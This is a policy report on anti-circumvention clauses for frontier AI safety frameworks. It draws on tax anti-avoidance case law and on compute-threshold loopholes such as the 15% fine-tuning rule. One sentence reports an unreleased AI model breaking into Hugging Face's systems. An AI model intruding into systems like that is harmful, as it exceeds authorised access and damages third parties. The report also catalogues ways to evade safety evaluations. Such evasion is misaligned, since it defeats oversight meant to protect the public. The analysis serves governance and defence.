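# Anti-Circumvention Clauses in Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments

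## Safety commitments and the ways to comply while defeating them

Several AI companies have published promises about their own strongest models. They will test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and if the tests show such an ability they will add safeguards or stop. The document that holds these promises is a safety framework. The company drafts it, applies it and can change it. An anti-circumvention clause is wording in such a document that stops the company from keeping to the letter of a promise while defeating the point of it. (In copyright law the same phrase means something else: a ban on breaking the digital locks that protect films, games and software.)

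### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, described the form in a September 2024 primer: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays release or development until it does. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the company to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not deploy or store the model.

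To put that sentence into practice, a company has to define a threshold, an evaluation, safeguards, a halt condition and governance.

The capability threshold describes the level of dangerous ability that triggers the obligation. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model is High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. (METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models.)

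Companies use evaluations to test whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which amateurs would try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers can instead run a laboratory version with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or put chemistry and biology questions to the model, which was the most common method when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the options. A poor score on easy questions is decent evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it has reached it. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, since a model that looks weak may do far better with other prompts, extra training or access to tools. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when a model seems close to the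 threshold in tests.

One kind of safeguard limits what users can get out of the model, by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. The other protects the weights from theft, because a thief who has them can remove the refusals.

A halt condition applies when the safeguards are not ready in time. It may stop only release, or it may also stop development, which is a much greater burden for a company.

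Governance rules determine who makes decisions, who is told about them and how the policy may be changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. That officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

METR found that all twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025 included deployment safeguards and a clause governing how the company can change its commitments. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven expressed an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during evaluation.

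OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how these commitments work in practice. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyberattack abilities and then required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on September 1 after more tests. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the rating brought stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after the Astra findings and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It described the pause as time it wanted to take to meet its own standards, not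 as a halt that its framework compelled.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It ranked models by "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. On December 18 of that year, OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, calling it "a living document". OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it.

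Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework was looser. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the company did not say which safeguards went with which capability level and left the choice to be made case by case. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". The second option allows the company to honour the commitment without ever stopping.

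Governments then took up the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated a framework during 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

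### The versions on record

Anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework needs to know which text applies, and the texts change often.

| Company | Framework | Latest version on record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 |
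| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Listed without a version number, as of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Listed without a version number, as of December 2025 |

The last three rows are based on METR's December 2025 survey, and any of those companies may have revised its text since. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) presented as the third version of a "voluntary framework". This version separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

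OpenAI's position is less settled. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. The company was still rating models under it in September 2026, though it had already said it would rewrite the document, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this practice.

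Some commitments are now made outside the frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described voluntary steps that Anthropic, the company Amodei leads, had taken and hoped "to formalize over time". One was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Even a sincere promise in an essay has no amendment clause, so the company has no stated duty to announce a change or keep a record of the earlier promise.

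### Two laws that lean on these texts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for their frontier models, as the statute defines them. The developer still chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the framework must describe, among other things, how it sets them and how it judges whether a model has reached them. A company that departs from the framework it published under the statute now violates state law and can face civil penalties, whereas before it would only have broken a voluntary commitment.

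Companies sign the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories undertake to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This last condition matters because once a model has passed the highest tier, no further result can trigger any action.

Neither law simply makes the voluntary frameworks binding. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and notes that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, not the statute's. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 to cover both SB 53 and the European Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore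 fall outside both laws. Legal force also makes the exact wording matter more, because a company that faces penalties for breaking its text has more reason to find conduct that fits it.

### Circumvention and its neighbours

Circumvention is conduct that fits the wording of a commitment but defeats its purpose. Breach, honest interpretation, error and open revision can all look like circumvention to outsiders. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy gives examples of breach, honest interpretation and error. The review is still on the page that lists the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026).

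A breach violates a commitment's wording, but it can be trivial. Anthropic reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The delay violated the wording but left the purpose more or less intact, which is the reverse of circumvention.

A company interprets a commitment honestly when the wording supports two readings and it picks one for reasons it would give in public. For example, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing autonomy, although on one reading it needed to amend the policy first. It disclosed this, said it thought the new tasks were a stronger test, and removed the ambiguity from the next version of the policy.

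Error is harder to distinguish from circumvention. Some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such a test can miss a dangerous ability while satisfying the letter of a commitment to test. The omission is a mistake as long as the company does not know about it, but becomes circumvention if the company finds out and keeps the convenient result anyway. Anthropic disclosed the gap, judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps.

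In open revision, the company changes the text, publishes the change and accepts the criticism. This is legitimate, and a framework that nobody could correct would soon be a bad one. Revision starts to become circumvention when it allows a model that the old text would have held back, and the company can give no reason for the change that would apply without that model.

These distinctions depend on a company's knowledge and motives, which outsiders seldom see. Outsiders can partly judge them by asking whether the company would have done the same thing if it had never made the commitment. For example, a company that retires a test because every new model gets full marks would have retired it anyway, but retiring a test in the week a model is about to fail it calls for an explanation.

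A commitment's purpose can also be hard to pin down. OpenAI has a fairly specific aim for High models, which is not to deploy them until it has sufficiently minimised their risks. Anthropic's policy has a much broader aim, that the benefits of its models to the world should exceed their costs. A critic could try to show that a particular release defeats OpenAI's aim, but Anthropic can defend almost any release as consistent with its own.

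### Four moves

Circumvention of a safety framework mostly takes one of four forms. The example given for each is invented.

A company can defeat a safety commitment while technically complying with it by redefining the evaluation. For example, a company that promised new safeguards once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks could swap in harder tasks a week before the test. This is possible because the threshold describes real-world harm, which a test only approximates, and the company usually chooses the test. Weak elicitation has the same effect but leaves less evidence, because the company keeps the same test and puts less effort into drawing out the model's capabilities.

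A company can also avoid obligations by changing what counts as one model. Obligations apply to a covered model, which is any model or system within the framework's scope, and engineers have wide freedom to decide where one model ends and the next begins. For example, a company could split a system that would cross the biology threshold into a planning model and a chemistry model, test each alone, and let its app pass messages between them. Under its policy, Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Grouping can close this gap, but it can also let a company clear a stronger model using evidence from a weaker one.

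The third move is to reclassify the deployment. OpenAI must have its safeguards for a High model ready before it deploys that model, so when they are due depends on what it counts as deployment. For example, a company could give a model to four hundred business customers, call it a research preview, and put off the safeguards it had promised for launch. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, raises the same problem. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover every model it has deployed publicly, but they cover an internal model only if the company has determined that it poses certain risks well beyond those of models in an earlier report. Anthropic limits its own discretion by treating any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research as meeting that test.

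Last, a company can rewrite the commitment itself. *On the morning of a launch, a company raises the threshold that its new model would have crossed and records the change in its log.* Under Anthropic's amendment clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. Anthropic must then publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", with a record of the differences. This requires more procedure than the invented company followed, but it still allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect, without advance notice.

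## How the law treats conduct that obeys a rule and defeats its purpose

Tax lawyers have worked on this problem for most of a century. A tax applies to whatever fits a written description, so people with money at stake arrange their affairs to fall just outside that description. Legislatures and courts have responded with general anti-avoidance rules, which disregard any arrangement made to defeat the purpose of a body of rules, and specific anti-avoidance rules, which each block one named manoeuvre. American judges developed an early version of the general rule in a case about a woman who wanted to sell some shares.

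### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. A sale of the Monitor shares would bring a large profit, but the direct route was expensive. United Mortgage would owe tax on the gain, and Gregory would owe a surtax on the dividend when she took the money out. She chose a longer route, which Justice Sutherland described when the case reached the Supreme Court in 1935:

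1. On September 18, she set up a new Delaware company, Averill.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24, she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only asset.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, the price less part of what her United Mortgage shares had cost. The government wanted to tax the whole price as a dividend.

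Gregory relied on the statute's wording. The Revenue Act of 1928 did not tax shareholders on shares they received under "a plan of reorganization". A reorganisation included any transfer of assets between companies if the transferring company or its stockholders controlled the receiving company immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred assets to Averill, and Gregory, its only stockholder, controlled Averill. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, agreed with her. It found that every step was real, and thought that a statute drafted in such detail left little room to infer what Congress meant.

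The appeals court reversed. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Judge Learned Hand (1934) accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that a wish to avoid tax does not spoil a transaction that otherwise qualifies. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had written the exemption for businesses that want to merge, divide or reshape their holdings, and assumed they would do so for reasons connected to the business, but Averill had no business. The Supreme Court agreed. Sutherland put the tax motive aside, asked whether Gregory had done "the thing which the statute intended", and concluded that she had not.

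Both judges accepted that the steps had happened and that Averill was a valid company. Hand corrected the tax commissioner for treating the steps as void, and called them a sham only in the sense that they were no part of running either company's business. Gregory lost because the steps did not fit the meaning of "reorganization." Someone who objects to an AI company's conduct could similarly argue about what "model" or "deployment" means in a promise with a known purpose, without proving bad faith. But Hand conceded the Board's point that the room for interpretation shrinks as a text becomes more detailed, so drafters who fill a framework with exact definitions give its readers less scope to look past the wording.

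### Treating several steps as one

British courts moved more slowly. Under the Duke of Westminster's case (1936), a court that found a document genuine could not look behind it to some supposed underlying substance. Promoters used this rule to sell ready-made losses to people with taxable gains.

W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, had made a gain of £187,977 and bought one of these schemes. It made two loans of £218,750 each to a company inside the scheme, on terms that let Ramsay raise the interest rate on one loan if it cut the rate on the other by the same amount. A week later it raised one rate to 22% and cut the other to zero. It sold the 22% loan at a gain of £172,731, which it believed was exempt from tax. The borrower then went into liquidation, and Ramsay sold its shares in the borrower at a loss of £175,647, which it planned to set against the original gain. A finance house had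 supplied the money and got it back at the end. Apart from the fees, Ramsay was in the same financial position as before.

In the House of Lords, Lord Wilberforce (1981) kept the 1936 precedent but refused to apply it to each step separately. When the parties intend a series of steps to operate as a whole, a court may look at the whole, and taken together Ramsay's steps had produced neither a gain nor a loss. Ramsay's side had argued that closing gaps was Parliament's job, by "hole and plug" methods if necessary. Wilberforce replied that Parliament had created the tax "to operate in the real world, not that of make-belief", and that courts need not keep their approach fixed while avoidance techniques improve.

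Forty years later, the UK Supreme Court presented this as ordinary statutory interpretation in *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021). The owners of empty commercial buildings had leased them to shell companies with no assets, which then dissolved or went into liquidation. Nobody paid the local property tax, which falls on the person "entitled to possession". The leases were valid, but the court let the councils' claims go ahead. Parliament had meant the tax to put pressure on whoever could bring a building back into use, and the shells had no practical ability to do so. Under this approach, a judge should first work out which facts a provision covers, given its purpose, and then look at the actual facts realistically and as a whole.

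The councils also asked the court to ignore the shells' separate legal existence, but this argument failed. Liability for the tax built up day by day, so an owner who granted a lease avoided future liability but still owed any existing debt. An AI company could do much the same by handing a model to an affiliate before any safeguards fall due. A clause that covers only the evasion of existing duties would not cover that transfer.

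In a case about the Royal Bank of Canada, the UK Supreme Court divided over when and how the Ramsay approach applies. The decision left the law unclear, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*.

### The rules that legislatures wrote

Congress put the American economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). As Preng, Webber and Vasquez explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (2026), the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from the tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from tax. A transaction that fails either condition loses the tax benefit. The penalty is 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction, and good faith is generally no defence.

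The telecommunications company Liberty Global challenged the reach of this test in the Tenth Circuit case *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). The case concerned a plan the company had code-named Project Soy. When Congress rewrote the taxation of foreign earnings in 2017, it left a mismatch that depended on who owned a foreign company on the last day of the tax year. Over four days in December 2018, Liberty Global took three steps that created $4.8 billion of paper earnings in a Belgian company it controlled. In a fourth step, an affiliate sold its stake in that company to Liberty Global's British parent. Liberty Global treated the $2.4 billion gain as a dividend out of those earnings, deducted all of it and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

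For the appeal, the government did not dispute that Project Soy fitted the wording of the code. Liberty Global had admitted that its first three steps lacked economic substance, but argued that the doctrine did not apply, partly because some of the steps were basic business choices, such as how to organise a company. The court rejected this argument by two votes to one. Under the statute a "transaction" includes a series of transactions, so the majority assessed all four steps together. They reasoned that advisers would otherwise quickly learn to protect a scheme by including an ordinary step.

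The Treasury had also written a regulation to close this gap, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had issued it without notice and public comment. The government then won under the general doctrine instead.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*, is deliberately narrower. It starts with arrangements for which it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was "the main purpose, or one of the main purposes". That would include a good deal of everyday tax planning, so Parliament added the condition that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. If a judge finds an arrangement unreasonable but accepts that a reasonable person could defend it, the taxpayer wins.

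Judges must weigh the policy behind the tax rules, any contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer set out to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. If the tax authority, HMRC, proves its case, it makes "just and reasonable" adjustments, and the taxpayer can owe a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

EU courts developed a similar rule. In its 2006 *Halifax* judgment, on value added tax, the Court of Justice held that transactions are abusive if their result is contrary to the purpose of the tax rules and objective factors show that their "essential aim" was a tax advantage. The EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 set a less demanding test of purpose for company taxation. Member states must ignore arrangements that are not genuine if a main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law.

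Many tax treaties now contain a principal purpose test, which the OECD developed to stop companies from routing income through whichever country has the best treaty. A company loses a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement, unless the company shows that granting the benefit would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty provisions.

### One example under each test

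All of these tests start from a benefit, which in tax is a smaller bill and for an AI company might be an earlier launch. Most then require a finding that obtaining the benefit was the sole, essential or main purpose, or one of the main purposes. The decision-maker also compares the result with the object of the rule. This comparison can help the taxpayer, because legislatures sometimes deliberately reward transactions that have no economic point, as Congress did with a special type of company for exporters. Finally, the decision-maker disregards the contrived steps and applies the rule to what really happened, which is called recharacterisation.

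The outcome can depend on the strength of the purpose test. Suppose a company has promised a six-week biology evaluation for every new model, but not for updates to a model it already sells. It finishes a much stronger system and ships it as an update. Its internal emails record two reasons: customers' software will keep working without changes, which is true and worth money to them, and the company will skip the six-week evaluation and launch before a rival.

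| Test | What the decision-maker must find | Result for the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | The company had no reason except to skip the evaluation | It wins, because the compatibility reason is genuine |
| Essential aim or main purpose | Skipping the evaluation mattered more than compatibility | It depends on the emails |
| One of the main purposes | Skipping the evaluation mattered a great deal, even if compatibility did too | It loses on purpose |
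| UK double reasonableness | As in the row above, and no reasonable person could defend the choice | It may win if respected engineers would call the system an update |
| Treaty principal purpose test | Skipping the evaluation was one of the principal purposes | It loses unless it can show that the release fits the aim of the promise |
| US economic substance | Nothing meaningful changed apart from the benefit, or the company had no other substantial purpose | It wins if the "transaction" is the release, and probably loses if it is the label |
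| Reading the word by its purpose, as in *Gregory* | "Update" does not sensibly cover a much stronger system | It loses, whatever its motives |

The US economic substance test fits this case badly. It works against tax shelters because they have no real effect. The scheme in Ramsay ended where it began, and the first three steps in Liberty Global changed nothing of substance. But releasing a powerful model changes a great deal. A safety framework that borrowed this test would miss most of the conduct that matters, unless the clause also required the decision-maker to examine the label or the timing separately from the release.

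The reading in the last row would be most useful to an outsider, because it can be applied without access to internal emails. The statutory tests also reduce the need for such evidence by letting a judge infer purpose from the circumstances. In the UK, it is enough that the conclusion about purpose "would be reasonable".

### Specific rules

Specific rules are clearer than broad ones but cover less conduct. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act protects the thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU, at which large online platforms take on extra duties. A company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get under them, and the European Commission can still designate a company that tries this as subject to those duties. An engineer could also do most of these things to an AI system.

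American companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before they close the deal. Under Rule 801.90, officials disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law "to the substance of the transaction". The rule covers every method of avoidance but protects only this one obligation. A similar clause may suit an AI company that is willing to protect its promise to evaluate models but nervous about a purpose clause over its whole framework.

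The rules on cash deposits show how hard purpose can be to prove. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who breaks a larger sum into smaller ones "for the purpose of evading" those reports commits a crime called structuring, even if the money was legally obtained. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Reno casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the trial judge had not required prosecutors to prove that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

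A companion regulation applies whatever the customer's purpose. A bank must add together cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same day, and report the total if it exceeds $10,000. This kind of rule, called an aggregation clause, has a great advantage for outsiders trying to check an AI company's conduct, because they do not have to determine the company's intent.

### Rules, standards and creative compliance

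Legal theorists describe the choice between exact and general wording as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so the extra drafting is worthwhile when the same conduct comes up often. Standards are better suited to conduct that is rare and varied.

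On that reasoning, a safety framework should have rules for routine matters, such as how often to test, and standards for unusual ones, such as a new way of joining several models together. But Kaplow's argument depends on someone other than the regulated party applying the standard. If the company itself decides what "reasonable" means, it can do so with a particular launch in mind.

David Weisbach, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), explained why exact rules do badly against people who plan around them. A simple rule gives wrong answers in some cases, which drafters tolerate when those cases are rare, but taxpayers then seek them out and make them common. Drafters can respond by adding more and more detail, or by keeping the simple rule and adding a general standard against abuse. A 2010 House of Representatives report, which the Tenth Circuit quoted, likewise stated that a system made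 only of rules "cannot efficiently prescribe the appropriate outcome of every conceivable transaction".

The sociologist Doreen McBarnet and the lawyer Christopher Whelan gave the name "creative compliance" to using the law's wording to escape its control without breaking it. Their paper *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) examines how British companies kept debts out of their accounts by placing them in businesses that did not legally count as subsidiaries. For example, a business counted as a subsidiary if the parent could appoint a majority of its directors. A parent could avoid this test and keep control by appointing exactly half the directors and giving them more votes than the others.

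Lawmakers and accounting bodies moved towards broader tests of control and substance. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that this would solve the problem. Companies facing a broad test ask for guidance on what it means, the guidance becomes a new set of rules, and planners look for ways around those rules. This report later uses field data to examine whether general clauses do better in practice.

### The objection from legal certainty

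Judge Allison Eid dissented in Liberty Global's case. Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", and Eid read that word as a separate requirement the government must meet before the two conditions apply. In her view, the majority had merely consulted the statute's purpose, "effectively handing the government a blank check". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated the phrase in its brief for a rehearing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, a paper-industry association argued that companies relying on the code in good faith could face strict penalties without fair notice of the standard.

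In August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States*, with three judges dissenting. Judge Eid pointed out in the order that the US Tax Court had recognised a separate relevance requirement in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). The taxpayers in *Patel* still lost and owed the 40% penalty.

This objection is reasonable, even though businesses that want lower taxes have an obvious interest in making it. As the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* noted, detailed rules let taxpayers and the government work out what is due with reasonable accuracy, and taxpayers may generally rely on those rules when planning. But Liberty Global is a poor example of unfair surprise, because its executives knew before the company completed Project Soy that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. Someone who makes an unusual choice for honest reasons has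 a much stronger complaint.

Defenders of general rules usually respond by adding safeguards to reduce the doubt. Under the UK's *Finance Act 2013*, HMRC must prove that an arrangement was abusive and that its adjustments are fair. Courts must take account of an Advisory Panel's opinions and of the guidance the panel has approved. The Act also has a partial safe harbour, under which following an established practice that HMRC accepted at the time counts as a sign that an arrangement was not abusive.

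A clearance gives more certainty because an official answers before the party acts. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission informally advise companies on whether a planned deal needs notification, and Australia's tax office will rule in advance on whether its general anti-avoidance rule applies. The US Internal Revenue Service will not rule in advance on economic substance. According to Hani and Tebbs, whose law firm filed a brief supporting Liberty Global, the agency's internal procedures for years limited when examiners could raise the doctrine, but it then relaxed them. Preng and colleagues date the more aggressive approach to 2022. A safeguard that the enforcer can withdraw on its own gives little protection to the people relying on it, and an AI company's internal promise of restraint has the same weakness.

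An AI company worried about vague clauses could similarly ask an outside panel whether a planned release fits the purpose of its promise. The review would take time, but probably less than a dispute after the launch.

### A text with no legislature behind it

Judges who apply these doctrines look for a purpose that somebody other than the taxpayer chose. In *Hurstwood* they found it in the history of taxing empty property, and in *Gregory* Judge Hand used committee reports. A safety framework has no comparable record. Its drafters may have disagreed about what a promise was for, and the company can supply a convenient purpose once a dispute begins. A company that wants outsiders to hold it to the spirit of its framework therefore has to write down the purpose of each promise, preferably beside the promise itself.

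An AI company writes the safety framework that binds it, and can also amend and interpret it. By contrast, Gregory could not amend the Revenue Act, and Liberty Global could not decide what Congress had meant. Even the "hole and plug" approach that Ramsay's lawyers preferred assumes that Parliament has a reason to close the loophole. In a voluntary framework, the only party able to close a loophole may be the company that benefits from it.

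Recharacterisation is also less useful for AI than for tax. A court can decide in 2026 that a company owed tax for 2018, and the company can pay with interest, but a developer cannot go back and run a pre-release evaluation after its model has helped someone do serious harm. An anti-circumvention clause for AI has to take effect before the release, so someone has to hear about the manoeuvre in advance.

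Some objections to these doctrines, however, lose their force when applied to voluntary commitments. A judge who looks past the words of a tax statute may be taking over the legislature's job at the expense of a citizen who did not write the rules, but a company that adopts an anti-circumvention clause imposes it on itself. Wilberforce restated the old principle that people owe tax only where the words are clear. That principle protects individuals against the state, and a company interpreting its own promise to the public has no similar claim to the benefit of the doubt.

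### Good faith and ambiguous wording

Contract law is a closer comparison for a framework, because the parties write their own terms. In the United States, the parties to a contract must carry it out in good faith. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential 1981 summary of American law, gives examples of bad faith that include "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" and "abuse of a power to specify terms". The second phrase fits fairly well when a company promises to act at a threshold and then sets the threshold where no model will reach it. German law also has a general duty of good faith. English law does not, although English courts have implied such a duty into some long-term contracts.

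Even where a duty of good faith applies, American courts are generally unwilling to use it to override an express term. If a framework plainly allows the company to replace an evaluation whenever it likes, a court might find that replacing one to let a failing model pass breached that duty, but the company would keep its power to replace evaluations.

When a term has two reasonable meanings, courts tend to prefer the one that is worse for the party who wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. This doctrine, contra proferentem, suits frameworks unusually well because the company writes every word. If "deployment" might or might not include a preview for four hundred customers, the company would have to treat the preview as deployment. But the doctrine doesn't help when the wording is clear but weak. American courts also treat it as a last resort when other methods have failed to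 show what the parties meant, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019).

Neither doctrine applies automatically to a framework that a company has merely published, because there may be no contract and no other party. A company can still adopt the same approach by stating that it will follow the more cautious of two reasonable readings. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to amend its policy before it replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy.

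## Technical analysis: dividing or reshaping a model to stay below a threshold

AI developers can reshape what a rule applies to more freely than taxpayers can. Engineers routinely copy, shrink, extend and combine models, and each of these operations can change whether a model falls below a threshold. Rules that count computing power provide the clearest examples, because simple arithmetic is enough to work out what each rule covers.

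### Why laws count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For many large language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

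Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but uses it because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also plan their compute before training starts, so a compute threshold can impose duties before there is a model to test.

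Under the EU AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Most voluntary frameworks use capability thresholds instead, but whether a framework has legal force can still depend on training compute. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework for frontier models, and a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under that law.

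### Fine-tuning and the 15% rule

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to gain capability without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, model expansion and extra compute at the time of use. Its estimates of the compute savings date from early 2025 and come from experiments not designed to measure them. The savings may well have changed since then, though *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the same four techniques.

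Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its general abilities and uses most of the compute. Fine-tuning continues training on smaller, selected data, for example to teach the model to follow instructions. Both stages use the same underlying operations, so a developer whose model is just below a threshold could keep training it on general data, call the extra training fine-tuning, and end up with much the same model that a longer pre-training run would have produced.

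Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest addition that reliably improves a model, because they did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and the Hugging Face site alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The calculation uses a scaling law in which a model's error in predicting unseen text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in that error is about 1%, so the calculation uses a fall of about 2% to give confidence that the improvement is real. This fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, and the extra 14.4% is rounded up to 15%. A developer would have to count its fine-tuning once the compute used for it, over one round or several, exceeded 15% of the original training compute.

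This figure is based on average prediction error, which is not a measure of danger. Fine-tuning a model on virology papers could make it much more useful for biology without changing its average error on general text much. The paper also includes an exception to its rule, a training method that drastically improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 14%:

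9 × 10²⁵ + (0.14 × 9 × 10²⁵) = 1.026 × 10²⁶

Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning does not count, so the model officially stays at 9 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold. A cumulative test adds the two stages and puts the model over the threshold. If the developer had added 16%, the model would have exceeded the threshold under both tests. The 15% rule therefore lets the developer calculate exactly how much training it can add without raising the official total.

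The baseline matters too. If the developer could compare each round of fine-tuning with the latest version, two rounds of 14% would bring the model to about 1.17 × 10²⁶ without either round counting. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by comparing the rounds' total with the original model.

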